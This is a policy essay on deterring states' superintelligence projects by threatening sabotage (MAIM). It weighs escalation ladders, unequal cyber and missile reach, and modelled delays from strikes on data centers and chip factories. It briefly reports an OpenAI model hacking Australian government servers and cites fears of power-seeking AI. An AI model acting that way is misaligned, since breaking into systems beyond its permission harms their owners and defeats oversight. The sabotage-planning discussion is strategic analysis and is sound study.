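# Unequal cyber and military reach as a limit on deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

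## What does it mean to deter an AI project by threatening sabotage?

Sabotage deterrence means discouraging a state from pursuing an AI project by threatening to disable it. The relevant projects aim to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some strategists argue that such threats could keep any one country from racing to superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union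 launched a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

One fear is that AI might give a country what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. The usual account is that a country would gain this lead by using AI to do AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, calls this an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A country only months ahead when the recursion starts could then move too far ahead for rivals to catch up, and its AI systems could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that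 the lead would probably be enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could use them, since better sensors could find even the quietest submarines.

Many people doubt that superintelligence would bring supremacy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks, would not bring automatic dominance, because the state that had it would still need to find uses for it that were worth the cost. These are reasonable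 objections to the claim that superintelligence brings supremacy, but they are weaker against the claim that governments will fear it, and that fear is enough for a government to start threatening sabotage. Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

The other fear is that an AI's builders will lose control of it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Small-scale incidents make this fear harder to dismiss, though they fall far short of losing control of a superintelligence. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), recounts how news broke during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. This fear also extends to more countries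 than the first. A close ally of the United States may not worry about American power at all and still, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, have good reason for alarm if American AIs start designing their own successors.

What can a frightened state do? It can try to catch up, or steal the technology, or negotiate. Rendall and colleagues observe that states which feared a rival's decisive lead have in the past resorted to preventive war. Against a nuclear-armed rival that is an appalling option, and sabotage looks attractive mainly by comparison. Stokes recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. As Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report, a state that had fallen behind could attempt sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and the latter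 "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". (The headline about strikes is a good deal louder than the recommendation, which is for an exercise.)

It remains open whether leaders would carry out a threat of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they add that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare disruptions. They are surely right about the preparation, but it does not show that any president would order sabotage.

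### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM's core claim is that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the bid before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because the motive is strong and the sabotage comparatively easy. Two of them, Schmidt and Hendrycks, were less definite in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which appeared the same week. They wrote that they expect MAIM to *become* the default as nations recognize the possibility. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's recommendations would turn into stable deterrence.

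The same name covers both a description and a set of recommendations. The description is that states can sabotage each other's AI projects and will want to. The recommendations, which are meant to make that situation less dangerous, are that states should discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, open their projects to some inspection, and avoid hardening them too heavily. Hardening means protecting a project through better security, burial, dispersal or air defense. The description could be false even if the recommendations were excellent, for instance if one side were unable to sabotage the other's projects.

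The recommendations center on an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. The mildest is espionage, which lets a state learn what its rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, which the victim may take for an accident or bad luck. Open cyberattacks follow, then physical strikes on data centers, which the proposal treats as a last resort, and finally wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that each step is meant to signal rising discomfort and the possibility of worse to come, so that the rival can stop before the worst happens. The ladder works only for a state that can take every step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call dangerously unstable. They are worried about defenses improving everywhere,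 but a country with poor hackers and good missiles would be in the same position today.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is partly historical. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years, according to the article in Time, and a tense but stable standoff followed. Unlike MAD, in which a state retaliates after it is attacked, MAIM involves disabling the rival's project beforehand.

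Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that a saboteur, unlike a state threatening retaliation, can stay anonymous, since a developer who expects the project to fail has reason to hold back whoever is to blame. But retaliation can fall on almost anything the enemy values, while sabotage has to hit one particular project, which may be spread over many sites, and hit it in time. A state can therefore be quite good at retaliation and still have almost no ability to sabotage an AI project.

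Some analysts at the RAND Corporation would rather not rely on such threats at all. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to build counters to whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries field, however the race turns out. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This advice is in tension with MAIM, because resilience makes a project harder to sabotage, and under MAIM a project that nobody can sabotage is the danger.

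### Denial, punishment and compellence

Three older terms from strategy describe what such threats do. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a car owner who fits a theft-prevention device and leaves nothing valuable inside, so that thieves try an easier target. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm in return. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Compellence uses a threat to make a state stop something it is already doing, as when the United States pressed the Soviet Union in 1962 to remove missiles it had already placed in Cuba.

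MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the developer faces the prospect that its money and effort will be wasted. Punishment comes in only at the top of the escalation ladder, where a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Swan's car owner only has to protect the car, but a state that practices denial by sabotage has to reach something inside another country, probably under guard, and so needs abilities that ordinary denial doesn't require. A country with excellent defenses at home and no means of acting abroad can deny an invader its territory but can't stop another country from building a superintelligence.

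The line between deterrence and compellence is also blurrier for AI than it was for Cuba, because large AI projects are already running. A threat against a fully automated recursion that nobody has begun is deterrence, while a demand that a rival shut down a training run in progress is compellence. An Atlantic Council analysis adds that deterrence works by threatening force, while compellence often involves using it, so a state that uses force has by definition failed to deter. By that standard, covertly sabotaging a rival's data center is already a failure of deterrence, even if the operation is low on the escalation ladder and meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja would not accept this, since they treat early escalation as another way to tell a rival where the limits are. The disagreement is partly about words, but it means that "deterrence" in this literature includes some actual sabotage.

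According to the same analysis, successful coercion is easy to see because someone backs down in public, while successful deterrence produces no visible event. If no state races to build superintelligence over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether threats of sabotage were part of the reason.

### The "threat of sabotage" regime

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a survey of research questions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more cautious account. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and a regime called Threat of Sabotage. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries keep one another's AI at a low level by threatening to interfere with more ambitious projects. This requires no treaty, because each government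 restrains its own developers to avoid interference.

Barnett and Scher say that such a regime *may* be a default, but that they are considerably uncertain whether it would arise or last. In their view, its stability depends on visibility (how well states can see into each other's projects), sabotage capability (how much they can do about what they see), and breakout time (how long a country would need to advance in secret past the tolerated level). For the threat to work, rivals must be able to notice and respond within the breakout time.

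Governments could work on all three. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance over each other's territory, as a precedent for more visibility, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped ships, as a precedent for longer breakout times. They also ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" might look like, and suggest a ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines. Two states could therefore agree to be vulnerable to each other, but it is less clear why a strong state would make itself vulnerable to a weak one.

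The regime also requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for foreign governments to watch and, if necessary, disrupt. Barnett and Scher raise this as a question about governments in general, but governments differ in capability, and defenses that stop a capable criminal gang may also stop a small country's cyber command. They also worry that sabotage may become less effective as victims learn from each attack and close more gaps. They rate the regime's risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as middling, and they prefer an agreed halt.

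Barnett and Scher list three cases as evidence that states sabotage rivals' technology: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will take such risks, but they don't support the *mutual* part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because the sabotage went only one way. Iran and North Korea did not disable American or Israeli nuclear programs in return, and Germany never sabotaged the Manhattan Project.

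### Who can reach whom

Most writing on the subject is imprecise about who makes the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to superpowers in some places and to any rival in others, as if all of them could reach the target. Delaney's restatement of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts with what "great powers" fear and ends with what "countries" will do about it. Hendrycks and Khoja write of "capable nations", which leaves open which nations are capable. Barnett and Scher's glossary limits the regime to the great powers and names only the United States and China. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, summarize MAIM as the idea that nations will be "mutually motivated" to sabotage each other, but nations may well share that motive without all having the means to act on it.

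Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the means of sabotage exist. The compute for a leading project (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) costs billions of dollars and fills buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. These are all facts about the target, and whether a country can exploit them depends on its own capabilities. A country can attack an above-ground data center only if it has missiles of sufficient range or some other way to reach it.

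Deterring an AI project by threatening sabotage requires reach, which is a state's ability to find a rival's project, get to it, and damage it enough to delay it seriously. Any of these can fail without the others. Finding the project may be the hardest. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the MAIM proposal understates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress reliably. Getting to the project can mean cyber reach, which works through computer networks, software or suppliers, or kinetic reach, which is physical force such as missiles, aircraft, drones or explosives. Agents on site can help with either. A threat deters only if the damage would matter to the developer, so a state that could cause only an afternoon's outage lacks reach in this sense.

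States differ widely in all of these respects. The United States and China lead in AI and have large cyber and conventional forces. Russia has a weak AI industry and a vast nuclear arsenal. The article in Time describes a scenario in which Vladimir Putin, much like Xi Jinping, responds to an American bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja later allowed that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, so a state that lacks the reach for sabotage may still be dangerous. Other nuclear-armed states, such as India and North Korea, can threaten mass destruction, though perhaps not at the distance or with the precision that sabotage requires. Middle powers have substantial wealth or forces but cannot compete at the frontier of AI development. Examples are Japan, Iran and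 France, which also has nuclear weapons. Small states have little wealth, military force or AI capability, and the MAIM proposal mentions the pariahs among them chiefly as "rogue actors" who must not get hold of dangerous AI.

For any two states on this list, each may be able to disable the other's AI project, or neither may be able to. If only one can, the threat is one-way. Most countries have no project at the front of AI development, so they have no such project for the leaders to sabotage and no obvious way to threaten the leaders' projects.

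## How does unequal reach decide whether a threat deters?

A developer facing a threat of sabotage has to judge whether the rival could disable the project and whether it would try. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists capability and will separately among seven conditions for deterrence, and adds that the threatened loss must outweigh what the developer stands to gain. Abecassis applies the list only to the United States and China threatening each other, but a little arithmetic extends it to cases in which only one side can make the threat.

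### A condition for deterrence

Let r be the chance that the rival can disable the project, counting everything it could attempt, and let w be the chance that it would try. The chance that sabotage stops the project is q = r × w. For the developer, G is the gain from finishing, and L is the extra loss if sabotage succeeds, such as wasted money, wrecked buildings or a wider conflict. V is the value of holding back, including any AI the developer can still build and any restraint that other states offer in return.

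A developer that presses on gets G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. It therefore holds back when

(1 − q)G − qL < V,

which is the same as saying that q is greater than (G − V) / (G + L). This assumes that the attack could come in time and that the target does not strike the attacker's forces first.

As an invented example, let G = 100, L = 30 and V = 40. The developer then holds back if q is above 60/130, or about 0.46. A rival with r = 0.9 and w = 0.6 gives q = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Pressing on is worth 0.46 × 100 − 0.54 × 30 = 29.8, which is less than the 40 from holding back, so the threat deters.

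If a rival would certainly attack but has only a 30 percent chance of disabling the project, q is 0.3. Pressing on is then worth 70 − 9 = 61, so the developer goes ahead. More resolve can't help this rival, because w is already 1 and q can never exceed r. A state whose reach is below the threshold cannot deter this developer, however frightened or determined it is. States with more reach than that need less resolve as their reach grows. With r = 0.5 a state needs a w of about 0.92, and with r = 0.9 it needs only about 0.51.

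These are all the developer's estimates, since, as MIRI notes, a threat is credible only if the other side believes in it. A state might deter by bluffing about reach it doesn't have, or fail to deter because it has hidden its reach too well. The condition also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. Abecassis points out that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble with a favorable average outcome, and that frightened or ambitious ones might accept risks they would normally avoid. The real threshold could therefore be lower or higher than the formula gives, but q still can't rise above r.

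Separating r from w also helps clarify other people's arguments. For example, Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive attack could eliminate a rival's AI program, which is a doubt about r. They also note that the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, which is mainly a reason to doubt w.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. Multiplying these gives 42 percent, which is roughly q for a Chinese attack on an American project. (Delaney then multiplies by a further 60 percent, the chance that the United States backs down, to reach about 25 percent for the whole argument.) The 42 percent figure is hard to apply to other countries because the 60 percent chance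 of sabotage depends on both willingness and ability. A country as alarmed as China but with a small fraction of its means would have a much lower q.

### What if halting costs as much as sabotage?

Even a rival with excellent reach might fail to deter a state from developing AI, according to an objection raised in 2025 by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting AI development would leave a state essentially as badly off as suffering an attack. It would lose the program either way, so it would have little reason to halt.

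V and L are both near zero in this case, because the developer gets almost nothing for holding back and loses almost nothing extra if sabotage succeeds. At zero, the threshold is G/G, or 1, so only certain sabotage deters. A one-in-ten chance of finishing is still worth 10, while holding back is worth nothing. Small increases in V and L lower the threshold only slightly. With both at 5, it is just over 0.90, so a rival with r = 0.9 that is certain to attack still narrowly fails to deter.

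Mazarr later added that such a developer has a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. The condition leaves out this possibility, which would only make deterrence harder.

Abecassis raises a similar worry about G. If leaders believe that superintelligence would bring lasting world dominance, G is enormous. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 in the example, with V and L unchanged, moves the threshold from 0.46 to 0.93. Abecassis also argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. If the developer could rebuild after an attack and still expect 50 from finishing late, even certain sabotage would not deter it, because holding back yields only 40. In tabletop exercises described by Abecassis, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis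 concedes that this is a limited sample, and the players had no real data centers at risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to press on, and they doubt that any state would press on at all costs once it expected the full response. Their reply has several parts, and these affect different quantities in the condition:

- They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and not to AI development in general. A state could then hold back and keep most of its AI program, so V would be well above zero.
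- Early, mild sabotage, as a warning of worse to come, would raise the developer's estimate of w, and also of L if it begins to fear a wider war.
- A developer that pressed on would have to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research. That lowers G.
- A state that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions, and its rivals would find severe action easier to justify. That raises w again.

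The point about V is the strongest, but it isn't decisive. The RAND objection assumes that the rival demands a complete halt, and a demand to give up only the recursion is much easier to accept. But most of G is also supposed to come from the recursion, so a state might keep all its ordinary AI and still think it was giving up most of what it stood to gain. The point about hardening is weaker. Hardening costs money, but it also lowers r, and a developer would pay for it only if it expected the protection to be worth the price.

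V also depends on what the threatening state does with its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* assigns a state that refrains from racing a payoff of 3 if its rival also refrains and 0 if the rival races, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. A state that threatens sabotage while racing itself therefore weakens its own threat by making holding back less attractive to its target. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke American escalation if it did this, but that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI.

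Nothing in this exchange helps a state with poor reach very much. A more modest demand lowers the threshold. Early sabotage can raise w, but only if the state is able to carry it out.

### Missing steps on the ladder

The number r combines several kinds of attack, and a state may be capable of some but not others. Each step on MAIM's escalation ladder has its own r and w. Covert operations are comparatively easy to order, but Karl Mueller notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that attacks small enough to conceal or deny may also do less damage. Missiles do more damage, but leaders are much more reluctant to fire them. Delaney expects that the more severe a method is, the much less likely China would be to use it.

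Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cyberattack would disable the project half the time and that the rival would launch one nine times in ten, so q is 0.45. Suppose also that a missile strike would work nine times in ten but the rival would order one only one time in five, so q is 0.18. Neither figure reaches the threshold of 0.46, so neither threat would deter the developer alone. If a rival can do both, and has the same one-in-five chance of ordering a missile strike whenever the project survives the cyber stage, its q is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.18, or about 0.55, which is enough to deter the developer.

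A state that cannot use cyberattacks or covert sabotage has to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles at another country. It will usually do nothing, and the developer can predict that. The lack of milder options probably also makes the threat of a strike less believable, because a state with only missiles cannot escalate gradually. Abecassis suggests that an escalation ladder helps a state demonstrate its determination bit by bit until its rival takes it seriously, and that a state may need to try milder attacks to learn whether harsher ones are necessary.

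A footnote in *Against racing to AGI* extends its warning about missile-only threats to states with unequal reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that deterrence may become unstable if only some of the relevant states lack milder methods, or if those states have them but can't do enough damage to the project that worries them. Such a state may see few other ways to survive when an opponent seems close to a decisive strategic advantage.

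Mistakes are more dangerous when a state can enforce its threat only with missiles. Such a state might wrongly conclude that its opponent is training its most advanced AI in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. It may then consider firing missiles at that data center, which would risk nuclear escalation. A state with a full range of options, from cyberattacks to missiles, could make the same error and begin with a cyberattack, which would still be serious but would leave time to discover the mistake.

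So a state with missiles and no milder options may be easy to ignore for years and then become very dangerous in a panic. A state with good hackers and no missiles that can reach the target is less alarming, but a developer who can survive its cyberattacks need not fear a physical strike from it.

### Why the target's power to retaliate matters

The chance w that a state would attack depends heavily on the target. Wildeford and Delaney argue that threats of escalation can deter sabotage. Their example is the American warning, made explicit in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, that a severe cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They would have much less to fear from sabotaging a project in a country with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, so their w would be higher there even if the project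 worried them less.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the up-front cost. With I = 5 and π = 0.5, both invented, the prize must exceed 110 if retaliation would cost 100, and 1,010 if it would cost 1,000. Sabotage of an AI project is in one way worse for the attacker than this. Destroying a data center leaves the target's missiles where they were, so even a complete success offers no protection from retaliation.

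The same paper argues that this restraint breaks down in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could no longer retaliate. On that view, a state that is falling behind has to weigh retaliation now against helplessness later, so w might stay high even against a nuclear power. James Fearon disputes the premise in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed state, which could respond to threats over vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. A government that believed Fearon would see less reason to attack a rival's project. Nobody can settle the question in advance, and what governments believe will affect w more than the truth will. Those beliefs will have little effect on r, because being alarmed does not give a state the missiles or hackers it lacks.

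Retaliation for sabotage can be non-nuclear, but the threat of sabotage in return may not be enough to deter an attacker. Mueller warns that a state losing the race might be content to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", accepting the loss of its own modest AI program to destroy the leader's much better one. A country with almost no AI to lose would find the trade even more attractive. To deter it, the target has to threaten something else the country values, such as its armed forces or its economy. The United States can threaten almost any country this way, but a small state with a promising AI project can threaten very few. Even the United States would need to know whom to punish, and Mueller thinks it is very difficult to use threats of retaliation to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden.

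Poor reach can make a state less willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state without enough confidence in its attack cannot credibly threaten one. That is plausible for missile strikes, where the attacker would accept a large risk of war for a small chance of success. It is less plausible for the kinds of sabotage that put the attacker at least risk. Mueller observes that if an attacker would lose very little by trying, even a minuscule chance of success may not put it off. A weak state might therefore often attempt sabotage that a developer can safely ignore.

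### Three kinds of pair

Whether two states can deter each other depends on r in both directions. In a mutual threat, each state has enough reach to deter the other's project if it is also willing to attack. In a one-way threat, only one state has that much reach, and where there is no threat, neither does. The table shows an example of each, using the earlier threshold of 0.46.

| Kind of pair | A's chance of disabling B's project | B's chance of disabling A's project | Whose project could the threat hold back? |
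|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual threat | 0.8 | 0.7 | Both |
| One-way threat | 0.8 | 0.3 | Only B's |
| No threat | 0.3 | 0.2 | Neither |

MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, requires each state to be able to threaten the other. Each can then offer to hold back in return for the other's restraint and punish a broken promise by sabotage, so V is reasonably high on both sides.

A one-way threat removes most of that bargain. State A can forbid B's project while continuing its own, and B can't threaten sabotage to stop it, so B gains much less by holding back. If V falls from 40 to 10 in the original example, the threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.69, and the rival with r = 0.9 and w = 0.6 no longer deters the developer. To make its one-way threat work, a strong state may therefore have to offer something in exchange, such as limits on its own project or a share of the benefits. Otherwise it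 may have to carry out the threat.

State B may still have other ways to protect itself. If it has nuclear weapons, A may never dare to attack, and A's superior reach in the table would make little difference. A state that has reach but no advanced AI project of its own can also make a one-way threat, because its victim has no similar project to hit in return. In a related argument, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

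Sabotage deterrence cannot work between two states when neither can threaten the other's project, unless several weak states can together make a threat that none could make alone. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would put more pairs in this position. But hardening is expensive, and Mueller acknowledges that states weaker than their rivals struggle to defend themselves. Suppose that in the mutual pair only state A can afford to harden, and B's chance of disabling A's project falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The threat now runs only from A to B, though A has acquired no new weapon.

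## How much of an AI project must an attacker reach?

The chance r that a rival can disable a project depends on how much of it the rival would have to destroy. A frontier project, one that builds the most advanced AI, consists of chips in data centers, the power and cooling that keep them running, the factories that supply more chips, researchers and engineers, and the trained models, which are computer files. The data centers are the hardest of these to hide. The files are probably the hardest to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney discuss them mainly as something China could steal, but because they are easy to copy, a company can also keep backups in many places.

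### How concentrated is the compute?

The most detailed public count of AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. In late 2026, its *Data Centers* covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak electricity demand. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia.

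Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. The five largest have about 4.9 million, or 28 percent of the compute at the 99 sites in Epoch's database. Epoch estimates in its *Methodology* that the database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. The five largest sites therefore hold roughly an eighth of the world's total, and an attacker who destroyed all five would leave most AI compute untouched.

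Compute is much more concentrated among countries. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the American share of control over frontier AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's below 5 percent. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* sorts an older Epoch dataset by location and gives 77.6 percent for the United States and 10.8 percent for China. Control and location can differ because companies may build data centers abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Epoch's ownership estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips. The gap is also wide between individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one-eighteenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

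An AI project rarely runs in a single building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, which have other customers. Developers are also learning to train one model across several buildings and campuses, which Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes as a growing focus for the industry. An attacker who wanted to stop OpenAI would therefore have to hit several sites, most of them owned by other companies.

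### A model of strikes on compute

In 2026 a researcher built a quantitative model of how far destroying compute would set back American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. Critics of MAIM had mostly questioned whether leaders would dare to attack, and the researcher wanted to know what an attack would achieve.

Each target in the model is the amount of "effective compute" needed to train an AI system that the attacker wants to prevent. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles it. The targets correspond to two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and superintelligence. The model takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean. Most of its information on how countries divide that compute,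 and how it clusters at particular sites, comes from Epoch's data. Another AI Futures Project model estimates how fast algorithms improve. That pace also depends on compute, because researchers need chips for their experiments and AI systems do a growing share of the research. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target because of the attack.

Epoch's data on China are sparse, so the researcher started from a separate estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's compute. The model lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly cut off China's legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.

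The researcher ran four kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers only | 50–90% of the country's existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | The few factories that make and package leading AI chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only for an early attack |
| Both | Existing compute and the factories, once | A similar peak, but later attacks still cause long delays |
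| Continuing destruction | 90% of compute and the factories, then 90% of the new compute each month | Much longer delays than a single attack |

Overall, the researcher suggests thinking of such strikes as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario, and no scenario stopped a determined country permanently. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without using a model. It argues that sabotage is likely to slow AI but unlikely to halt it permanently, because some sources of AI progress don't depend on big clusters of chips in particular places.

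Even these delays require a very large attack. A few dozen sites may hold most of a country's compute, and the researcher conservatively estimates that an attacker would have to hit several dozen data centers and factories to cause a delay of several years. Each target may contain several buildings.

### Why destroying 90 percent buys so little time

A country that lost nine-tenths of its chips might not fall years behind, mainly because most of the chips it will use in a few years don't exist yet. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports Epoch's estimate that the world's AI compute doubles about every seven months.

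Suppose that one country's compute grows at the same pace, and call its stock on the day of the attack 1. After t months the country had planned to have 2^(t/7). An attack that destroys 90 percent removes 0.9 and leaves later deliveries alone, so the country actually has

2^(t/7) − 0.9.

This returns to 1 when 2^(t/7) = 1.9, which takes about six and a half months. The attack undid a tenfold increase that had taken the country 23 months, but delayed the country by less than seven months.

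The attack causes even less delay if the project needs more compute than the country has today. If it needs X times today's stock, the delay is 7 × log₂((X + 0.9)/X) months, which shrinks quickly as X rises. The last column below shows what happens if the attacker also destroys 90 percent of everything delivered afterward.

| When the country would have had enough compute | Compute needed, as a multiple of today's | Delay from one attack | Delay if destruction continues |
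|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 6.5 months | 23 months |
| In 12 months | 3.3 | 2.4 months | 23 months |
| In 24 months | 10.8 | 0.8 months | 23 months |

If the destruction continues, the country has a tenth of its planned compute at every date, so it always runs 23 months late. A single attack on a project two years from completion delays it by less than a month.

Chip factories are a different kind of target because attacking them removes future deliveries. If deliveries stopped for two years and then resumed at the old pace, every project that needed more than today's stock would be delayed by two years, while a project that already had enough chips would not be delayed. This is why attacks on factories in the model cause long delays early on but little delay later.

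These sums count only chips. In the researcher's model, losing compute also slows the search for better algorithms, which adds to the delay.

### Pooling what survives

A country under attack can also change how it uses its remaining chips. In the researcher's model, the government may give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and devotes all of it to AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

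Rough figures for the end of 2025 suggest that the United States could lose 90 percent of its AI chips and its leading laboratory could still have slightly more computing power for research than before, if it used nine-tenths of the surviving chips for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the world's stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 75 percent of that, it had about 11.3 million, and losing 90 percent would leave 1.1 million. Nine-tenths of those is about 1 million. OpenAI then used about 1.7 million, and Epoch AI estimates that it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, which gives about 0.9 million for research.

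Nearly everyone else in the country would lose their AI services, but the government would have to negotiate with only a few owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Pooling helps only while the leading laboratories use a small part of the national stock of chips. That was still true in May 2026, when *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You 2026) put the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Once a laboratory uses most of its country's chips, it has few left to take over, and China may reach that point before the United States does. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into huge clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. That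 would help China compete, but it would also leave fewer chips in reserve after an attack and put more of the project in one place.

Algorithms are the hardest part of a project to set back. The staff would still know what they had learned before the attack and could keep experimenting with whatever hardware survived.

### Would the country really keep building?

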